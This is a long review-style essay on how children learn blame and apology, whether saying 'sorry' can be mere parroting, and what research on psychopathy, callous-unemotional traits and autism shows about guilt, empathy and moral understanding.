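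The puzzle may also owe more to Kant than to Aristotle. *On R. S. Peters' "Reason and Habit"* (2021) argues that Peters treated habit as obedience to other people and reason as governing oneself, a contrast that Aristotle did not draw. Ray (2025), in *Parents and Peers*, accepts the Kantian contrast and tries to explain how children move from obedience to governing themselves. Parents teach a child to hold her impulses to a rule, but the rule remains theirs because she isn't their equal. She comes to regard rules as her own by making and defending them with other children, who recognise her as someone with a say. Ray takes the part about parents from Freud and the part about peers from the Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget, and thinks that each left out what the other explained. On this view, Maya may do more for Joel's moral education by telling him that his apology isn't good enough than the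 teacher does by making him say sorry.

### Rehearsals of blame

Strawson thought that blame, too, begins as practice. He wrote that in bringing up children, "rehearsals insensibly modulate towards true performances", and that punishing a child is both like and unlike punishing an adult. By "insensibly" he meant too gradually for anyone to notice, so neither Joel nor his teacher could name the day on which her blame became real.

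Carty (2025), in *Revisiting Response-Dependent Responsibility*, uses this remark to defend the theory that people are responsible because reactive attitudes towards them are appropriate, and not the other way round. The philosopher David Shoemaker compares this with humour. Perhaps all blameworthy people have in common only that they merit anger, just as all funny things may have in common only that they merit amusement.

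Shawn Wang has objected that anger is too crude for the job. Carty calls this the granularity challenge, and it goes roughly like this:

1. People can be responsible to slightly different degrees.
2. The appropriateness of reactive attitudes does not vary finely enough to match these differences.
3. So facts about responsibility cannot all depend on facts about which reactive attitudes are appropriate.

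In Wang's example, Heru and Henry both steal from Ann, and Heru is very slightly less capable of moral understanding than Henry. Heru therefore seems slightly less responsible, but Ann can't reduce her resentment of him by exactly that amount. To support this, Wang cites research in which people describe their own emotions only in rough terms.

Carty rejects the second premise. An emotion has several parts, such as attention, bodily feeling and the urge to act, and each can vary by small amounts. In research on fear, for example, the urge to act closely matches the size, speed and distance of the threat. Reactive attitudes also include a concern about how the other person regards us, and parents adjust this concern all the time as a child grows. They "half-suspend" their resentment, a term Strawson used of psychoanalysts, and are partly annoyed with the child and partly managing him. Carty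 therefore replaces the all-or-nothing theory with a graded one:

*Someone is blameworthy for an act to a given degree if and only if, and because, reactive attitudes towards that person for the act are appropriate to the same degree.*

This fits what parents do, but children are not the best example for answering Wang, who already accepts that we resent a young child less than an adult. The hard cases involve tiny differences. Even if Joel's father blames him more at eight than at four, it doesn't follow that his anger could reflect the difference between one week and the next. Carty claims only that fine differences in emotion sometimes match fine differences in people, which is more plausible but doesn't solve Ann's problem. A defender of the theory might do better to say that a certain amount of anger can be fitting even if nobody can feel exactly that amount.

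Adults' early blame may not even be a weaker form of resentment. Beglin (2024), in *The Participant Attitude and the Moral Psychology of Responsibility*, imagines parents who learn that their young child has hurt another child at daycare. They may care a great deal about how she treats people, yet feel no resentment or indignation, only worry about her or about whether they are bringing her up well. Beglin does not deny that parents can also blame their children. But if worry is the usual response, a small child will meet real resentment mainly from other children, which is another reason to think Ray is right about peers.

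### Blame as scaffolding

Strawson did not explain how rehearsed blame becomes genuine blame. McGeer (2018) offers an explanation in *Scaffolding Agency*. When we blame people, we normally assume that they can recognise moral reasons and respond to them. McGeer argues that blame also helps to create and maintain this ability. She calls blame "proleptic", a word she takes from Bernard Williams, because it treats people as already having the ability it helps to create.

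This is a familiar way of teaching a skill, though it sounds circular. A swimming teacher who says "You can do it" to a nervous child may be exaggerating slightly, and the child may manage the dive partly because the teacher said so. McGeer understands "You could have done otherwise" in much the same way. When we say this to someone who has behaved badly, we tell him that he is able to do better and urge him to do so. She thinks moral skill depends especially on other people's responses, because it is largely about how to treat them, and people have to keep working out together what they may expect of one another.

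If you blame me and I see that you are right, I feel sorry and take responsibility for doing better. You then forgive me, which makes me more confident that I can. If I think you are wrong, I may be indignant. We then have to argue about what I did, and at least one of us may learn something. When Maya shouts "You broke it!" and Joel shouts back "You had all the blocks!", he is answering her complaint, even though he isn't sorry. On McGeer's view, answering her already shows some grasp of what blame is.

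On this view, to be responsible, people need only be open to this kind of influence and experience it as a moral demand. *A Challenge for the Scaffolding View of Responsibility* (Gogoshin, 2023) questions whether this is enough. One reason for doubt is that a child might respond to other people's anger without responding to the reason for it. A boy who hates being shouted at will change his behaviour when people shout, and so will a dog. McGeer can reply that neither experiences the shouting as a moral demand. But a large part of our question is how a child comes to hear anger as a moral demand, and McGeer leaves the details to a future psychological account. She expects ordinary human emotions to be very important in that account. If they are, blame might teach less to a child who feels no guilt, although he could still learn from the arguments.

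Another worry is that McGeer turns blame into mere training. Strawson criticised philosophers who justified praise and blame only by their good effects on behaviour, because this seemed to make praise and blame tools for managing people. A teacher who blames Joel to improve him may seem to use blame in the same way.

McGeer replies in *P. F. Strawson's Consequentialism* that the purpose of a practice can differ from people's reasons for taking part in it. Friendship makes the world better, but someone who helped a friend only after calculating the general benefit would be a poor friend. You normally just help a friend who is moving flat, but you stop and think if he asks for help moving a body. Similarly, the teacher can blame Joel because he was unkind to Maya, and consider whether blame does any good only when something alerts her, such as signs that he is ill or doesn't understand what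 she means. The means also matter. McGeer sees nothing wrong with trying to change someone's mind by argument, but thinks it would be wrong to use a hypnotic drug.

This reply works better for two adults who resent each other than for teachers and parents, because a teacher's job is to improve children, and she will often act more disappointed than she feels. Her response when Joel answers back is a better test of whether she is only training him. If he says that Maya had asked him to knock the tower down, the teacher treats him as someone who can have reasons if she checks whether this is true, but is training him to say "sorry" if she will accept nothing else.

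### What children make of apologies

Children's beliefs about what an apology does are relevant to what they could learn from making one. In *When the Happy Victimizer Says Sorry* (2010), Craig Smith, Diyu Chen and Paul Harris told stories to children aged four to nine about wrongdoers who did or did not apologise. When there was no apology, the children tended to expect the wrongdoer to feel good about what he had gained, as in the happy victimizer studies. When he apologised, they expected him to feel bad and his victim to feel better. Children gave similar answers in a second study, in which the apology did not include the word "sorry".

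Even children who expect a thief to be happy can recognise remorse when somebody expresses it, so they know roughly what an apology is supposed to show. This makes it less likely that a four-year-old who says sorry is only repeating a word that pleases adults.

Children seem to understand what an apology does in a quarrel before they can fully recognise the guilt it is meant to express. In *Young Children's Responses to Guilt Displays* (2011), Amrisha Vaish, Malinda Carpenter and Michael Tomasello showed children videos of wrongdoers who either looked guilty without apologising or showed no guilt. Five-year-olds preferred the wrongdoers who looked guilty. They thought the others were meaner and expected the victim to be angrier with them. Four-year-olds did not make these distinctions, but they did distinguish between a wrongdoer who apologised aloud and one who didn't.

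Adults often have to ask a child to apologize, and the apology can still help. In *Say You're Sorry* (2018), Craig Smith and colleagues asked children aged four to nine about apologies that a child gave unprompted, willingly after an adult suggested it, or only under pressure. Children of all ages thought that a willing apology would make the victim feel better, whether or not an adult had prompted it. The seven- to nine-year-olds expected a coerced apology to help much less, while the younger children distinguished less sharply between willing and coerced apologies. If Joel apologizes only under pressure at four, he may sincerely think he has done enough, but at eight he would probably know that he hasn't.

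These studies used stories and videos about other people, and children may react differently when they are the victims. Smith and Harris (2012), in *He Didn't Want Me to Feel Sad*, found that four- to seven-year-olds who had lost out when another child shared unfairly felt better if they received an apology, and thought the other child nicer and more remorseful. In Marissa Drell and Vikram Jaswal's *Making Amends* (2016), an adult knocked over a plastic-cup tower that a six- or seven-year-old was building. Children who got an apology felt about as bad as those who got none, while those who got the adult's help rebuilding the tower felt better. The apology did seem to help the children think well of the adult again. Perhaps an apology matters more to a child who feels slighted than to one who mainly wants the tower back.

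None of this shows that telling children to apologise makes them more sorry, or more willing to apologise later. The studies measured what children thought or felt at the time, and did not follow up children whose parents prompted them often. In *I'm Sorry I Said That* (2006), Richard Ely and Jean Berko Gleason studied recordings of young children talking with their parents. As the children grew older, parents gave fewer direct orders to apologise and more hints. We would expect this change if Strawson's rehearsals work, but parents may also give fewer direct orders because the children have learned to apologise in some other way.

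### Children who object to what others do

Children also blame other people, sometimes long before they can fairly be blamed themselves. Behdadi (2024), in *Blame as participant anger*, describes three-year-old Nour, whose father has promised to let her lick the frosting off the beaters. He rinses them in the sink out of habit, and she cries angrily at him. Behdadi thinks Nour may be blaming him for breaking his promise, even if she is too young to be held responsible for breaking her own. A sceptic will say she is angry only because she didn't get the frosting. Adults get angry with broken headphones in this way without blaming them.

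One way to test the sceptic's explanation is to see whether children object when they have lost nothing themselves. Hannes Rakoczy, Felix Warneken and Michael Tomasello (*The Sources of Normativity*, 2008) taught two- and three-year-olds a simple game. A puppet then joined in and made a move that broke the rules. In a comparison condition, the puppet did the same thing where it was not a mistake. Children of both ages protested, criticised the puppet or tried to teach it more often when it had broken a rule. The three-year-olds did so more explicitly, by saying how the game ought to go.

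These children lost nothing through the puppet's mistake, so ordinary frustration doesn't explain their protests well. But a mistake in a game doesn't wrong anyone. Marco Schmidt and colleagues (2016), in *Young Children See a Single Action and Infer a Social Norm*, found that three-year-olds would protest even when a puppet did something differently from an adult they had seen do it once, although nobody had told them there was a rule. Three-year-olds seem ready to find rules almost anywhere. Their protests show that they think there is a right way to do things, but not that they understand what a moral wrong is.

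Two other experiments come closer to morality. In *Three-Year-Old Children Intervene in Third-Party Moral Transgressions* (2011), Vaish, Manuela Missana and Tomasello had a puppet destroy a picture or clay model that another puppet had made and left behind. The children protested more than when the puppet did something similar that harmed nobody. When the owner came back, they also told it what had happened and were kinder to it. In *Young Children's Understanding of Violations of Property Rights* (2011), Federico Rossano, Rakoczy and Tomasello found that two-year-olds often objected when a puppet tried to throw away something of theirs. Only three-year-olds objected more when the object belonged to someone else than when it belonged to the puppet.

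By three, then, many children object on behalf of other people. This supports Behdadi's view that they can make something like a moral complaint, although it can't show what Nour felt about the beaters. Her father meant no harm when he forgot his promise, and an adult in her place might be cross only briefly. Nour may not yet know that forgetting makes a difference. A child can apparently start to blame people before she knows much about what would count as an adequate reply to that blame.

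### Being told and understanding why

Children first learn many moral rules from what others tell them, and they are often right to believe it. The philosopher Alison Hills (2009), in *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology*, argues that believing what others say can give people moral knowledge without moral understanding. In her main example, Eleanor has always enjoyed eating meat but begins to wonder whether it is wrong. She asks a friend she knows to be reliable instead of thinking the question through, and believes her friend's answer that it is wrong. If her friend is right, Eleanor may well know that eating meat is wrong, but she does not understand why.

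Eleanor could take "because animals suffer" on trust as well, so merely adding it would not make her understand why the act is wrong. According to Hills, someone who understands this can follow another person's explanation, give one in her own words, work out from the reasons that the act is wrong, and reach the right conclusion in a similar case where the reasons are slightly different. Nobody can give someone these abilities in a sentence, though a good explanation can help her develop them.

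Hills sees nothing wrong with young children relying on what they are told, but she thinks adults should usually aim for understanding, because they need it to justify themselves to others and to do the right thing for the right reasons. Paulina Sliwa replied in *In Defense of Moral Testimony* (2012) that sensible adults often ask for moral advice. Someone too angry to judge her own part in a quarrel, for example, may do well to trust a fair-minded friend. This is a good objection to a general ban on taking moral advice, but it does less to show that the angry person comes to understand the matter as well as her friend does.

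The abilities on Hills's list do not include guilt or any other feeling, and Joel could have them all at fifteen. Laura Frances Callahan argues in *Moral Testimony* (2018) that full moral understanding also involves feeling and motivation, so someone who could explain perfectly why cruelty is wrong but was unmoved by it would still lack part of that understanding. People do say that such a person "doesn't really get it", but the phrase is as ambiguous here as it is about Joel. The ambiguity matters to teachers because more explanation might help a pupil who lacks understanding but would not help one who lacks only the motive.

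### Five marks of parroting

A learner parrots a moral phrase when he uses it where others would but without the understanding it normally expresses. The phrase sounds the same whether or not he understands it, so one has to look at what else he can do. A learner who is parroting usually has trouble with new cases, reasons, excuses, and repair, and with how he behaves when nobody is watching. Joel's "sorry" to Maya can serve as an example.

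Suppose that a week later Joel invites everyone except Maya to his birthday party, and she cries. No teacher has ever told him to say sorry for leaving someone out. If he has learned to say it only after knocking things down, he won't think of it now, but if he has some idea of what it is to hurt someone, he may see that this is like kicking the tower. A single failure proves little, since many kind children would miss a case this subtle. But if he never goes beyond the cases adults have taught him, he has probably learned only a routine.

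The teacher could also ask Joel why he is sorry. It is a good sign if he says "Because she was making it for her dad" and a bad one if he says "Because you told me to". A stock reason such as "It hurt her feelings" is harder to judge, because children hear it almost as often as "Say sorry". To find out more, she can change the facts, in line with Hills's account, and ask whether kicking the tower would have been wrong if Maya had finished with it and wanted it down. A boy who has only memorised the reason will probably say yes.

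Excuses are confusing because people say "sorry" for accidents as well as for wrongs. Others would still have expected Joel to say it if he had tripped and fallen into the tower. To understand the difference, he has to know that "I didn't mean to" is a good answer to Maya's complaint if he tripped but not if he kicked the tower. He should also accept it from her when she trips over something of his. Children can parrot excuses too. Many small children discover that "I didn't mean to" works on adults and say it after doing something on purpose.

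When Joel says sorry and Maya is still angry, he protests, "But I *said* sorry!" He seems to think that saying the word is all he has to do. If he understood what he had done to her, he might see that she can be angry for a while longer, and that picking up the blocks would help more than repeating the apology. Drell and Jaswal's participants also responded better to practical help than to an apology.

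The final test is whether Joel still apologises when the teacher leaves the room. If he apologises only when she is there, his apologies are probably meant for her. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because a shy child may be too embarrassed to apologise without help, and a well-drilled one may apologise out of habit even when she is away. The test also tells us more about what motivates a learner than about what he understands. At fifteen, Joel would fail only this test, so his conduct alone doesn't show that he is parroting.

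A determined adult could coach Joel on any of these points, just as she coached him to say sorry. The same problem arises with language models, which have learned from a vast number of other people's explanations and apologies. But if Joel can deal with cases, excuses and complaints that nobody prepared him for, it no longer matters much that he began by repeating a word.

He might reach that point without ever feeling sorry. Many of his apologies would then be insincere, since people who say "I'm sorry" after doing wrong are usually claiming to regret it. But if he knows exactly what regret an apology should express, to whom and for what, he seems to understand apologies.

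## People who lack guilt or empathy: evidence from psychopathy and autism

Joel is invented, but clinicians describe real people much like him, who can explain why a cruel act is wrong, commit it, and feel no remorse. The severe form of this condition is called psychopathy. Researchers usually measure it with Robert Hare's Psychopathy Checklist, which scores people for traits such as superficial charm, lying, impulsiveness and lack of remorse. Scores vary continuously, and fewer than one person in a hundred reaches the conventional cut-off, according to Sinnott-Armstrong in *Are Psychopaths Responsible*. If people can learn what a moral wrong is only by feeling guilt or sharing a victim's distress, psychopaths should never have learned it.

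Autistic people are a useful comparison with psychopaths because many autistic people find it hard to tell what others are thinking and feeling, while many psychopaths are good at this and use the skill. Nobody could raise children to lack guilt or empathy to see what they fail to learn, so these two groups are the closest thing to an experiment.

### Blair's theory of distress

The psychologist James Blair proposed that signs of distress normally make people stop an attack. He took the idea from research showing that animals can end a fight by signaling defeat, as when a losing dog bares its throat, and called the human version the violence inhibition mechanism. When a toddler hits another child and the child cries, the toddler finds the crying unpleasant and stops. After many such episodes, even the thought of hitting becomes unpleasant. *Neurobiological basis of psychopathy* presents this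 as ordinary conditioning, in which the victim's distress punishes the act. Unlike Hoffman's theory, this account doesn't require an adult to explain anything.

A child who isn't bothered when others cry would miss these lessons. He could still learn that teachers punish hitting, but they punish talking in class too, so the two rules would look much the same to him. Blair therefore expected psychopaths to treat moral rules as conventions, and to say that hitting would be fine if a teacher allowed it.

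In *A Cognitive Developmental Approach to Morality* (1995), Blair gave the moral/conventional task to ten psychopathic men and ten other men in secure British hospitals. The other men separated moral rules from conventions, much as four-year-olds do. The psychopathic men generally didn't, and when they explained why an act was wrong, they mentioned the victim's pain less often. Blair had predicted both results. But the psychopathic men said that breaking a convention would be wrong even with permission, whereas he had expected them to say that hitting would be all right with permission.

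According to Levy (2013), in *Psychopaths and blame*, Blair's explanation was that the men hoped for release and wanted to show how seriously they now took every rule. This is plausible, but the comparison group was also locked up and presumably wanted release too. If the psychopathic men were trying harder to impress, they misjudged how to do it, since a reformed person need not insist that children keep quiet after the teacher has said they may talk. Levy also mentions the interpretation that psychopaths regard all rules as moral ones. Ten men are too few to decide between these explanations.

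Later attempts to repeat the finding only partly supported it. Levy describes a study by Mairead Dolan and Rachael Fullam in which adolescent offenders high in psychopathy could tell which transgressions were moral. They were unreliable only when asked whether an authority could permit the act. They had apparently learned the categories in some other way.

### Removing the reason to look good

Aharoni, Sinnott-Armstrong and Kiehl (2012), in *Can psychopathic offenders discern moral wrongs*, changed the task so that prisoners could not do well by condemning everything. They gave 109 offenders with varying degrees of psychopathy a list of transgressions, told them that half were wrong regardless of the rules, and asked them to identify which. Total psychopathy scores did not predict how well the prisoners did, although IQ and some individual components of psychopathy did. Aharoni and colleagues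 concluded that there was too little evidence to say that psychopaths cannot know what is morally wrong.

Levy thinks the new task changed the question as well as the incentive. Blair had asked his subjects what they themselves thought was wrong, but the new task in effect asked prisoners what most people would think. An anthropologist can answer that about a society whose morality she rejects. The prisoners also knew how many items belonged in each category, which made the sorting easier. Levy adds that intelligence explained 54% of the differences in their answers, as one would expect if clever prisoners were working out a pattern in how other people talk. Prisoners who scored high on the emotional part of the checklist did somewhat worse.

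These are good reasons not to treat the result as proof of understanding, but Blair's original prediction still fails. A man who saw no difference between hitting someone and talking in class should have had trouble sorting them, no matter whose opinion he was asked for. For familiar acts, at least, psychopathic prisoners can give the same list as everyone else, and in that limited sense they know which acts are wrong.

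Levy himself predicts that psychopaths who are asked the right questions, and have nothing to gain, will deny that some of these rules bind them at all. *Beyond Trolleyology* describes an experiment close to the one needed to test this. American online workers read moral dilemmas, and some said whether they personally found an act acceptable, while others said whether society would. If people with psychopathic traits differed only in their own standards, the traits should have been related only to the first group's answers. The results suggested that people with these traits have somewhat different standards and also see society's standards somewhat differently. However, online workers are very different from Blair's patients, and few of them can have been psychopaths.

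### How large the differences are

Most research on psychopathy and moral judgment has used two other kinds of test. In one, people say whether they would push a heavy man off a footbridge into the path of a runaway train to save five others. Most say they wouldn't. In the other, which derives from Kohlberg's work, people read about a man who could steal a drug to save his wife, then rate how much various considerations matter, from self-interest up to general principles.

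Marshall, Watts and Lilienfeld (2016), in *Do Psychopathic Individuals Possess a Misaligned Moral Compass*, combined 23 studies of these two kinds, with 4,376 participants. They scored the results so that a positive correlation meant people who were more psychopathic tended to give the less usual or less advanced answers. In a smaller analysis, they looked at how much weight people said they gave to different moral concerns.

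| Measure | Average correlation with psychopathy |
|---|---|
| Sacrificing one person to save several | 0.16 |
| Less advanced moral reasoning | 0.10 |
| Both kinds of test together | 0.14 |
| Both kinds, published samples only | 0.18 |
| Both kinds, unpublished samples only | 0.03 |
| Weight given to harm | −0.26 |
| Weight given to fairness | −0.17 |
| Weight given to loyalty | −0.07 |

A correlation of 0.14 means that psychopathy accounts for about 2% of the differences in people's answers. The result for moral reasoning could easily be due to chance (p = 0.11), and the gap between published and unpublished samples suggests that even 0.14 may be too high. Marshall and colleagues conclude that psychopathic people may differ subtly from others but do not have a pronounced, overall moral deficit.

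This counts strongly against Cleckley's claim that goodness and evil had no meaning for his patient, if he meant it to apply to psychopaths generally, but less against milder claims. About nine in ten participants were students or members of the public, many of whom had rated their own psychopathic traits on a questionnaire. The correlation didn't differ reliably between types of sample, but only about 400 participants were offenders or psychiatric patients. The results also varied widely. Four samples from a single research team gave correlations from 0.29 to −0.33.

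It is also doubtful whether the dilemmas measure a deficit. Someone may be willing to push the man out of indifference to him, or because he is a convinced utilitarian who cares about the other five. *Impact of Psychopathy on Moral Judgments about Causing Fear and Physical Harm* argues similarly that standard dilemmas test abstract principles and do not single out judgments about causing distress, where Blair's theory predicts a deficit. Neither kind of test covers excuses, apologies or what a wrongdoer owes his victim. A person could do well on both and still think, as the younger Joel did, that the apology should go to the teacher.

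Larsen (2020), in *Are psychopaths moral-psychologically impaired*, thinks researchers have been looking for the wrong result. The evidence shows only that psychopaths' emotions are weaker, but theories like Blair's tend to assume that psychopaths have none of the relevant emotions, and therefore predict that they cannot make moral judgments. Larsen suggests that if the emotional differences are a matter of degree, the differences in moral judgment should be too. This fits the small correlations, but so would many other theories, and Larsen's would be easier to test if it predicted how large the differences should be. His point also limits what we can learn from psychopathy as a natural experiment. Most of these people have felt some fear, some pity and perhaps some guilt, so they can't show us what someone with none of these feelings would understand.

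### Adolescents who expect less guilt

Some researchers have looked for the same pattern in young people with callous-unemotional traits, meaning little guilt, little concern for others and flat emotion. In the most useful studies, participants report separately how guilty they would feel about an act and how wrong it would be, because someone could judge an act wrong without expecting to feel guilty about it.

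In *Callous-Unemotional Traits Moderate Anticipated Guilt and Wrongness Judgments to Everyday Moral Transgressions*, Vasconcelos, Viding and colleagues (2021) showed cartoons to 47 boys aged 15 to 18 from an ordinary school. In one, a boy who is late for a train pushes somebody to the ground to get past. The participants imagined being that boy and rated their guilt and the wrongness of the act, each from 0 to 20. Ratings averaged 15.7 for guilt and 16.3 for wrongness. Boys who scored ten points higher on a 72-point scale of callous-unemotional traits tended to rate their guilt about 1.8 points lower and the wrongness about 1.5 points lower.

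Vasconcelos and colleagues expected boys with more callous-unemotional traits to anticipate less guilt but judge wrongness normally, as most research on adults has found. Instead, these boys gave lower ratings of both guilt and wrongness. Once the researchers accounted for anticipated guilt, the traits had little further connection with wrongness ratings. A sentimentalist would expect roughly this result if boys judge an act less wrong because they feel less about it. But a boy who thinks pushing people isn't very wrong will also expect to feel less guilty about it, so the judgment could instead be affecting the guilt.

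The main finding was that guilt and wrongness were less closely linked in the more callous boys. Among boys with average callousness scores, each extra point of guilt went with about 0.6 of a point of wrongness, compared with about 0.5 among boys who scored ten points higher. The more callous boys also took slightly longer to answer. Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest that these boys rely less on feeling and more on other cues. The data fit this, though the differences are small. Part of the connection between callousness and guilt is also built into the measures, because the questionnaire for callous-unemotional traits includes the item "I feel bad or guilty when I do something wrong".

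A larger study, *The Association Between Callous–Unemotional Traits, Externalizing Problems, and Gender* (Fragkaki, Cima and Meesters, 2016), gave 277 Belgian and Dutch adolescents ten stories about boys who did things such as stealing a CD, kicking a dog or changing a grade in a teacher's notebook. Participants said how the boy would feel and how they would feel if they had done the same. Those with more callous-unemotional traits gave fairly normal answers about the boy but unusual ones about themselves. They seem to know that other people feel guilty about such things, but not to expect to feel guilty themselves. Fragkaki and colleagues call knowing how others would feel "cognitive morality", but participants did not judge whether any act was wrong. The study shows that callous adolescents know something about when people usually feel guilty, but not that they think guilt is fitting, as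 Gibbard's definition requires.

Younger children with these traits also seem to judge differently. Wilke and Goagoses (2023), in *Morality in middle childhood*, studied 194 German children aged six to eleven. Those who were more callous or uncaring were more likely to say that a wrongdoer would feel good and that the act was acceptable. Since adults with psychopathic traits mostly judge acts as other people do, perhaps callous children start out behind and catch up. Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest that as people get better at working out what others think, they learn to give the answers others would give. If so, there is a slower way to learn which acts are wrong that relies less on guilt. But nobody has yet followed the same callous children into adulthood, and the two adolescent samples that Marshall and colleagues included are evidence against this, because the more psychopathic adolescents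 gave, if anything, more standard answers.

### Not caring or not understanding

The simplest interpretation of these findings is that psychopaths know right from wrong but don't care. Maaike Cima, Franca Tonnaer and Marc Hauser drew this conclusion in 2010, after finding that psychopathic offenders, other offenders and healthy people judged moral dilemmas similarly. The opposite interpretation is that psychopaths know what other people call wrong but don't understand what makes it wrong.

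David Shoemaker argued in 2011 that psychopaths' emotional deficit makes them insensitive to moral reasons, and that they are therefore not morally responsible. Finlay (2011), in *The Selves and the Shoemaker*, replies that this argument treats two different deficits as one. A person may fail to share what others feel, or may fail to understand it. Similarly, someone who is insensitive to a reason may be unmoved by it, or may not notice it.

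Shoemaker held that psychopaths only fail to share other people's feelings. Finlay agrees that this would explain why reasons don't move them, but says it would not explain why they fail to notice the reasons. A robber who can tell how frightened the cashier is already knows a fact that counts against what he is doing. It also seems too lenient to excuse him merely because her fear doesn't move him.

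Finlay thought that psychopaths probably fail to understand other people's feelings. He accepted, for the sake of argument, that they make unusual moral judgments and often give "the rules" as their reason. Since their behaviour shows that they give rules no weight, he concluded that they couldn't be expressing their own standards and must be trying to answer as normal people would. They ought to succeed if they understood other people's feelings, so Finlay inferred from their mistakes that they don't understand them.

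By Finlay's own reasoning, later evidence suggests the opposite conclusion, that psychopaths understand other people's feelings reasonably well but don't share them. Aharoni and colleagues found that psychopathic prisoners mostly succeed when they try to answer as other people would, and Marshall and colleagues found at most small differences on other tests. Vasconcelos and colleagues, summarising more recent work, say that people with high levels of psychopathy seem able to infer and describe what others feel, although Finlay could still cite earlier experiments in which psychopaths were poor at recognising emotions.

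Finlay raises an intermediate possibility in a footnote, which Shoemaker accepted in correspondence. Psychopaths may identify fear as blind people identify the colours of things, without knowing what it is like. Hare interviewed a rapist who agreed that his victims were frightened but said that he didn't really understand it: "I've been scared myself, and it wasn't unpleasant." He apparently didn't know why being afraid was bad for them, which is a large gap in his understanding of what he did. Someone who had felt ordinary terror but never guilt wouldn't have this gap, so a lack of guilt alone doesn't explain it.

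### Levy's argument from content

Levy accepts that psychopaths may learn all the rules but argues that their actions still differ in moral meaning from other people's. An act's moral meaning depends on what the person intends and which facts he knows and considers relevant. An ordinary robber knows that his victim's distress is a serious reason to stop, and goes ahead anyway. A psychopathic robber may also know about the distress and ignore it, but on Levy's view he has never seen it as a moral reason, so he shows less ill will and deserves less blame.

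To support this, Levy imagines a psychopath in a slave-owning society who breaks a local rule by not helping to hunt down an escaped slave. His neighbours regard this as a serious wrong. He has no moral objection to slavery, and just doesn't feel like joining in. We wouldn't say he had defied morality, since the rule is a bad one. But when he breaks a good rule, such as the rule against assault, he sees that rule in the same way, as something other people insist on. Levy concludes that the man's ignorance should excuse him in both cases.

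The example works only if we assume that the psychopath sees no difference between the two rules. Levy defends that assumption with weak evidence from the moral/conventional task and by suggesting that prisoners who do well on the task are only tracking how others talk. That may be true, but a man who knew why assault is wrong and didn't care would give the same answers.

Levy's second argument relies on a different deficit. Killing or injuring a person is especially bad because people have plans for their lives, and understanding this requires the ability to imagine oneself in the past and future. Many psychopaths seem bad at this. One prisoner said that he intended to become a chef, a surgeon, a pilot and an architect, although he had no relevant qualifications. Another felt no worse about the people he had harmed than about squashing a bug. Levy infers that such people can't fully intend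 to harm a person *as* a person. Perhaps some can't, but someone with unrealistic plans can still know that other people have plans, and plenty of disorganised people understand what it would mean to ruin someone's career. Levy limits this argument to psychopaths who plan badly and notes that others plan successfully for years.

### Saying the rule and appreciating it

Sinnott-Armstrong, who helped run the 2012 study, has since argued that psychopaths state moral rules without appreciating them. He and his collaborators showed prisoners words for moral wrongs, such as "murder". Most people automatically respond negatively to these words in less than a second, so fast that the response would be very hard to fake. Prisoners low in psychopathy responded this way. Those high in psychopathy responded much less or not at all to the moral words, although they responded normally to other unpleasant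 words.

This is better evidence than interviews with practised liars. It shows that psychopathic prisoners lack a quick aversion to words for wrongdoing, but it doesn't by itself show that they fail to appreciate wrongness. A surgeon may lose her automatic reaction to the word "blood" without understanding injuries any less. Sinnott-Armstrong might reply that the surgeon once had the reaction and learned from it. That could be true, but it is a claim about how people acquire understanding, which adults' reaction times can't establish.

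Tovar-Bohórquez (2026), in *Introduction to the Emotional Grammar of Psychopaths*, goes further and proposes that we should infer a psychopath's real moral judgments mainly from his behaviour. On this view, when he says that fraud is wrong and then commits it, he is only describing other people's norms. But ordinary people also do things they sincerely think wrong. If behaviour revealed what everyone really judged, nobody could act against their better judgment, and Aristotle's puzzle about how people do so would never arise.

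Whether we may blame psychopaths is a separate question, though philosophers often treat the two together. In *Psychopaths and Symmetry*, Talbert (2021) argues that if a psychopath hurts you because he thinks your pain is no reason to stop, you can reasonably resent him, even if he has no moral concepts. Talbert is answering Dana Nelkin, who compares this case with an imaginary psychopath who enjoys seeing other people have a good time. He gives them pleasure but not for their sake, so Nelkin doesn't think he is kind, and by the same reasoning she doesn't think the ordinary psychopath is cruel. Her imaginary psychopath is the reverse of Joel at fifteen, because he has a motive to treat people well but no idea why he should. Both philosophers stipulate that a psychopath can't see other people's pain as a reason, so their arguments don't show whether real psychopaths are like that.

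Victor Kumar thinks psychopaths are partly able to make moral judgments, because they have some of the features that he thinks usually go together in such judgments, or have them weakly. This fits the evidence better than saying they have the ability fully or not at all. Psychopathic people can list moral wrongs about as well as anyone, and usually know what others feel. But they give less weight to harm, and in Blair's study they mentioned victims less often when explaining why an act was wrong.

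Their view of accidents may also be unusual. In *Psychopathy Increases Perceived Moral Permissibility of Accidents* (2012), Liane Young, Michael Koenigs and colleagues compared 20 psychopathic prisoners with 25 others. The groups agreed about deliberate harm and failed attempts to harm, but the psychopathic prisoners judged accidental harm more acceptable. If anything, then, they accept excuses too readily, unlike the younger Joel, who ignored one when he wanted the boy with the heavy bag punished. Young and colleagues think this is because the victim's suffering makes little impression on psychopathic people. Other people may hesitate to call an accident acceptable because somebody got hurt, even when they know nobody is to blame, and it isn't obvious that this hesitation shows a better understanding of wrongness.

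### Kennett's argument from autism

The philosopher Jeanette Kennett used autism to argue that moral concern doesn't depend on empathy. Her paper *Autism, Empathy and Moral Agency* (2002) argues against the view, common among philosophers, that psychopaths lack a conscience because they lack empathy.

1. If people needed empathy to care about morality, those who have great difficulty with empathy would not care about it.
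2. Many autistic people have great difficulty with empathy.
3. Many autistic people care deeply about morality, and try hard to treat others fairly.
4. So people do not need empathy to care about morality, and the lack of it does not explain what is wrong with psychopaths.

Kennett drew on autistic people's accounts of themselves. The animal scientist Temple Grandin, for example, has described feeling like an anthropologist on Mars, working out by observation and reasoning what other people seem to know at once. Unlike Levy's anthropologist, who doesn't think the local rules bind her, Grandin takes the rules she has worked out seriously. Kennett concluded that the basic moral motive is a concern to act for good reasons, much as Kant thought, and that psychopaths lack this concern. According to PhilPapers, an online index of philosophy, she and Heidi Maibom have both argued that psychopaths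 have deficits in reasoning as well as in feeling.

Kennett's second premise is weak because the word "empathy" is ambiguous. The premise is true of many autistic people if it means that they find it hard to tell what others feel, but it is much less clear that they feel little when they do know. McGeer made a similar reply in *Varieties of Moral Agency* (2008), arguing that autistic people have strong feelings and concerns, including concern for others, and that some have a passion for order which makes unfairness and broken rules hard to bear. On her account, they are conscientious partly because of what they feel, so they are not examples of morality based on reason alone.

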